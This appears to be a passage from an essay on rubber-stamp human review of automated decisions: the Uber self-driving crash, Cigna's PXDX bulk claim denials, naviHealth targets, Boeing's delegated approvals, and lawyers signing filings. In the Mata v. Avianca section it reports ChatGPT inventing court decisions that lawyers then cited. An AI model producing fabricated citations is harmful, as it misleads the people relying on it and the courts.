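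One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it held too much water. They had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, and the tank they used to infer it was misleading because it stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage that helped set off the accident, but had kept the plant running. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error by the operators.

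Elish describes a similar reaction after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Video showed the driver looking down before the crash. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

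Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, so her argument is about how people divide the blame. In her counterexample, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. Investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public, and the technicians had seen no sign of it. Operators seem more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news immediately and they were visibly involved. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how common it is. The mock juries were slightly easier on a radiologist whose AI had made the same mistake, so they didn't always put more blame on the human when a machine was involved.

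People doing the job may see their responsibility differently. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose. An AI system had disabled zero, two, four or five of the actions, depending on the participant's group, but never the correct one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. The participants then rated their own responsibility.

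Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups, while those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Faas and colleagues conclude that overseers feel responsible as long as they have a meaningful choice, but none of the options could have saved the drone in the emergency that ended in the crash. The results also suggest that an organisation could make reviewers feel responsible by giving them two options, even if neither would help.

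Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in at most 50 of about 2,800 decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that people ignored this option because it could not resolve the emergency. A reviewer may also be reluctant to reject an action when the only alternative to approval is to leave a problem unsolved. Blaming that reviewer afterwards might satisfy the public, but it would not help the next reviewer catch errors.

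### Doctors who sign denials in bulk

American health insurers generally need a doctor to review a claim before they refuse to pay for treatment on medical grounds. The doctor reviews a proposed refusal, and signing it counts as approval. A miss is signing a refusal that the patient's records would have shown to be wrong.

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a system called PXDX at the insurer Cigna. Software checks each test or procedure against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will cover it, and sends mismatches to a company doctor. Internal documents showed that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000, which at that pace would take about 40 hours. Former employees said the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files.

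The doctors had little to lose from a wrongful refusal. Most of the bills were for a few hundred dollars, and Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. PBS reported that patients appealed about 0.2% of the 49 million refusals by American insurers in 2021. Each month the doctors received a spreadsheet showing how many PXDX cases they had handled.

The savings explain why Cigna didn't want a slower review. It expected that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives said processing an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so a careful review would have cost more than it saved. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided he had needed it.

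Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. In a lawsuit brought by patients, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed, but concluded that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PXDX. The parties were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had not decided whether the doctors' reviews were lawful.

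*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes negligence, where someone follows a machine without looking at evidence within easy reach, from excessive deference, where someone has seen contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. An error caused by an unreasonable workload is neither. If the former employees are right, the doctors were rubber-stamping by design, and telling them to trust the software less would not have given them time to read.

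*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, a doctor who did read the requests she reviewed. Nurses had recommended refusing these requests, in a separate process from PXDX. Day found that one nurse had entered a mother's name in place of her baby's, and that another had refused a scan of a patient's neck when the injury was to the hip. Cigna's spreadsheet listed four minutes for a typical request, and Day took longer than most of her colleagues. In 2020 her managers told her that they could dismiss her unless she raised her productivity score. Nobody would tell her how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions when she asked.

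Day's job was at risk if she checked carefully, but nothing similar happened to a colleague who quickly signed a wrongful refusal. Cigna disputes this account and called Day a disgruntled former employee. It said that it forbids rubber-stamping and doesn't reward refusals, and that refusals take longer than approvals. Another former Cigna doctor said refusals were quicker because the nurses had already written the wording for them.

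STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2023 that managers at naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, required staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. Staff who missed this target risked discipline or dismissal. Doctors signed the resulting refusals of coverage. UnitedHealth said that the algorithm was only a guide and did not determine coverage. Such a target gives workers a reason to keep quiet when they spot an error in the prediction.

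### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft designs on its behalf. Boeing pays and promotes these employees, so, like Gujarat's auditors, they depend on the company whose work they check.

After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a committee of the US House of Representatives examined the arrangement in its 2020 report on the aircraft. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The report cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees perceived undue pressure in this role and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

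The committee also found that several of these employees knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. The pilot considered this delay catastrophic, but the employees did not tell the FAA. They already had the information, so better training in spotting flaws would not have helped.

Employees who spoke up could annoy a manager or delay a valuable aircraft, while any blame for staying silent would come years later, if it came at all. Prosecutors later charged only one person, a former Boeing technical pilot, over the 737 MAX, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Still, the survey can't show that pressure caused the silence. Some employees may not have understood how important the test was, and the committee had no comparison with aircraft that FAA staff had approved themselves.

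### Lawyers who sign invented citations

Lawyers who sign a court filing risk a fine, public embarrassment and sometimes their careers if its contents are false. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had done the research but wasn't licensed to appear in that court, so the other signed the filing. He trusted his colleague, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years, and hadn't read the decisions.

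The airline's lawyers looked for the decisions and couldn't find them. The two lawyers who had cited them then stood by their filing, and the judge's order shows that this counted heavily against them. They had already committed themselves, like the officials in earlier experiments who kept investing in a failing project.

An invented case, unlike a flaw in a bridge, is quick to find, and the opposing side has every reason to look for it. Theory predicts that lawyers will check for invented cases, but many haven't. Before the end of 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions about material invented by AI, although many involved people representing themselves. The count doesn't show that penalties fail to deter lawyers, because more people were using AI every month and nobody records the invented citations that lawyers remove before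 filing.

### What failed approvals can't show

Journalists and investigators look into approvals that went wrong, so they rarely report how often people approve sound work under the same conditions. Suppose 18 of 20 disasters in an industry followed a rushed approval. That count alone doesn't show whether rushed approvals were more likely to fail. If 9,000 of the industry's 10,000 approvals were rushed, rushed and unhurried approvals failed at the same rate, one in 500. If only 5,000 were rushed, a rushed approval was nine times as likely to fail as an unhurried one.

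The Cigna figures have the same gap. They show how quickly doctors signed 300,000 refusals, but nobody has published how many were wrong. Appeals can't be used to estimate this, because few patients appeal and those who do may have unusually strong cases. If an independent doctor read a random sample of 1,000 refused claims and found 20 mistakes, the software would have been right 98% of the time even though the signatures added nothing. If the doctor found 300, a reviewer with time to read the files could have caught many of them. The doctor would also have to read a sample of paid claims, since a reviewer who feared complaints from patients might have approved unnecessary treatment.
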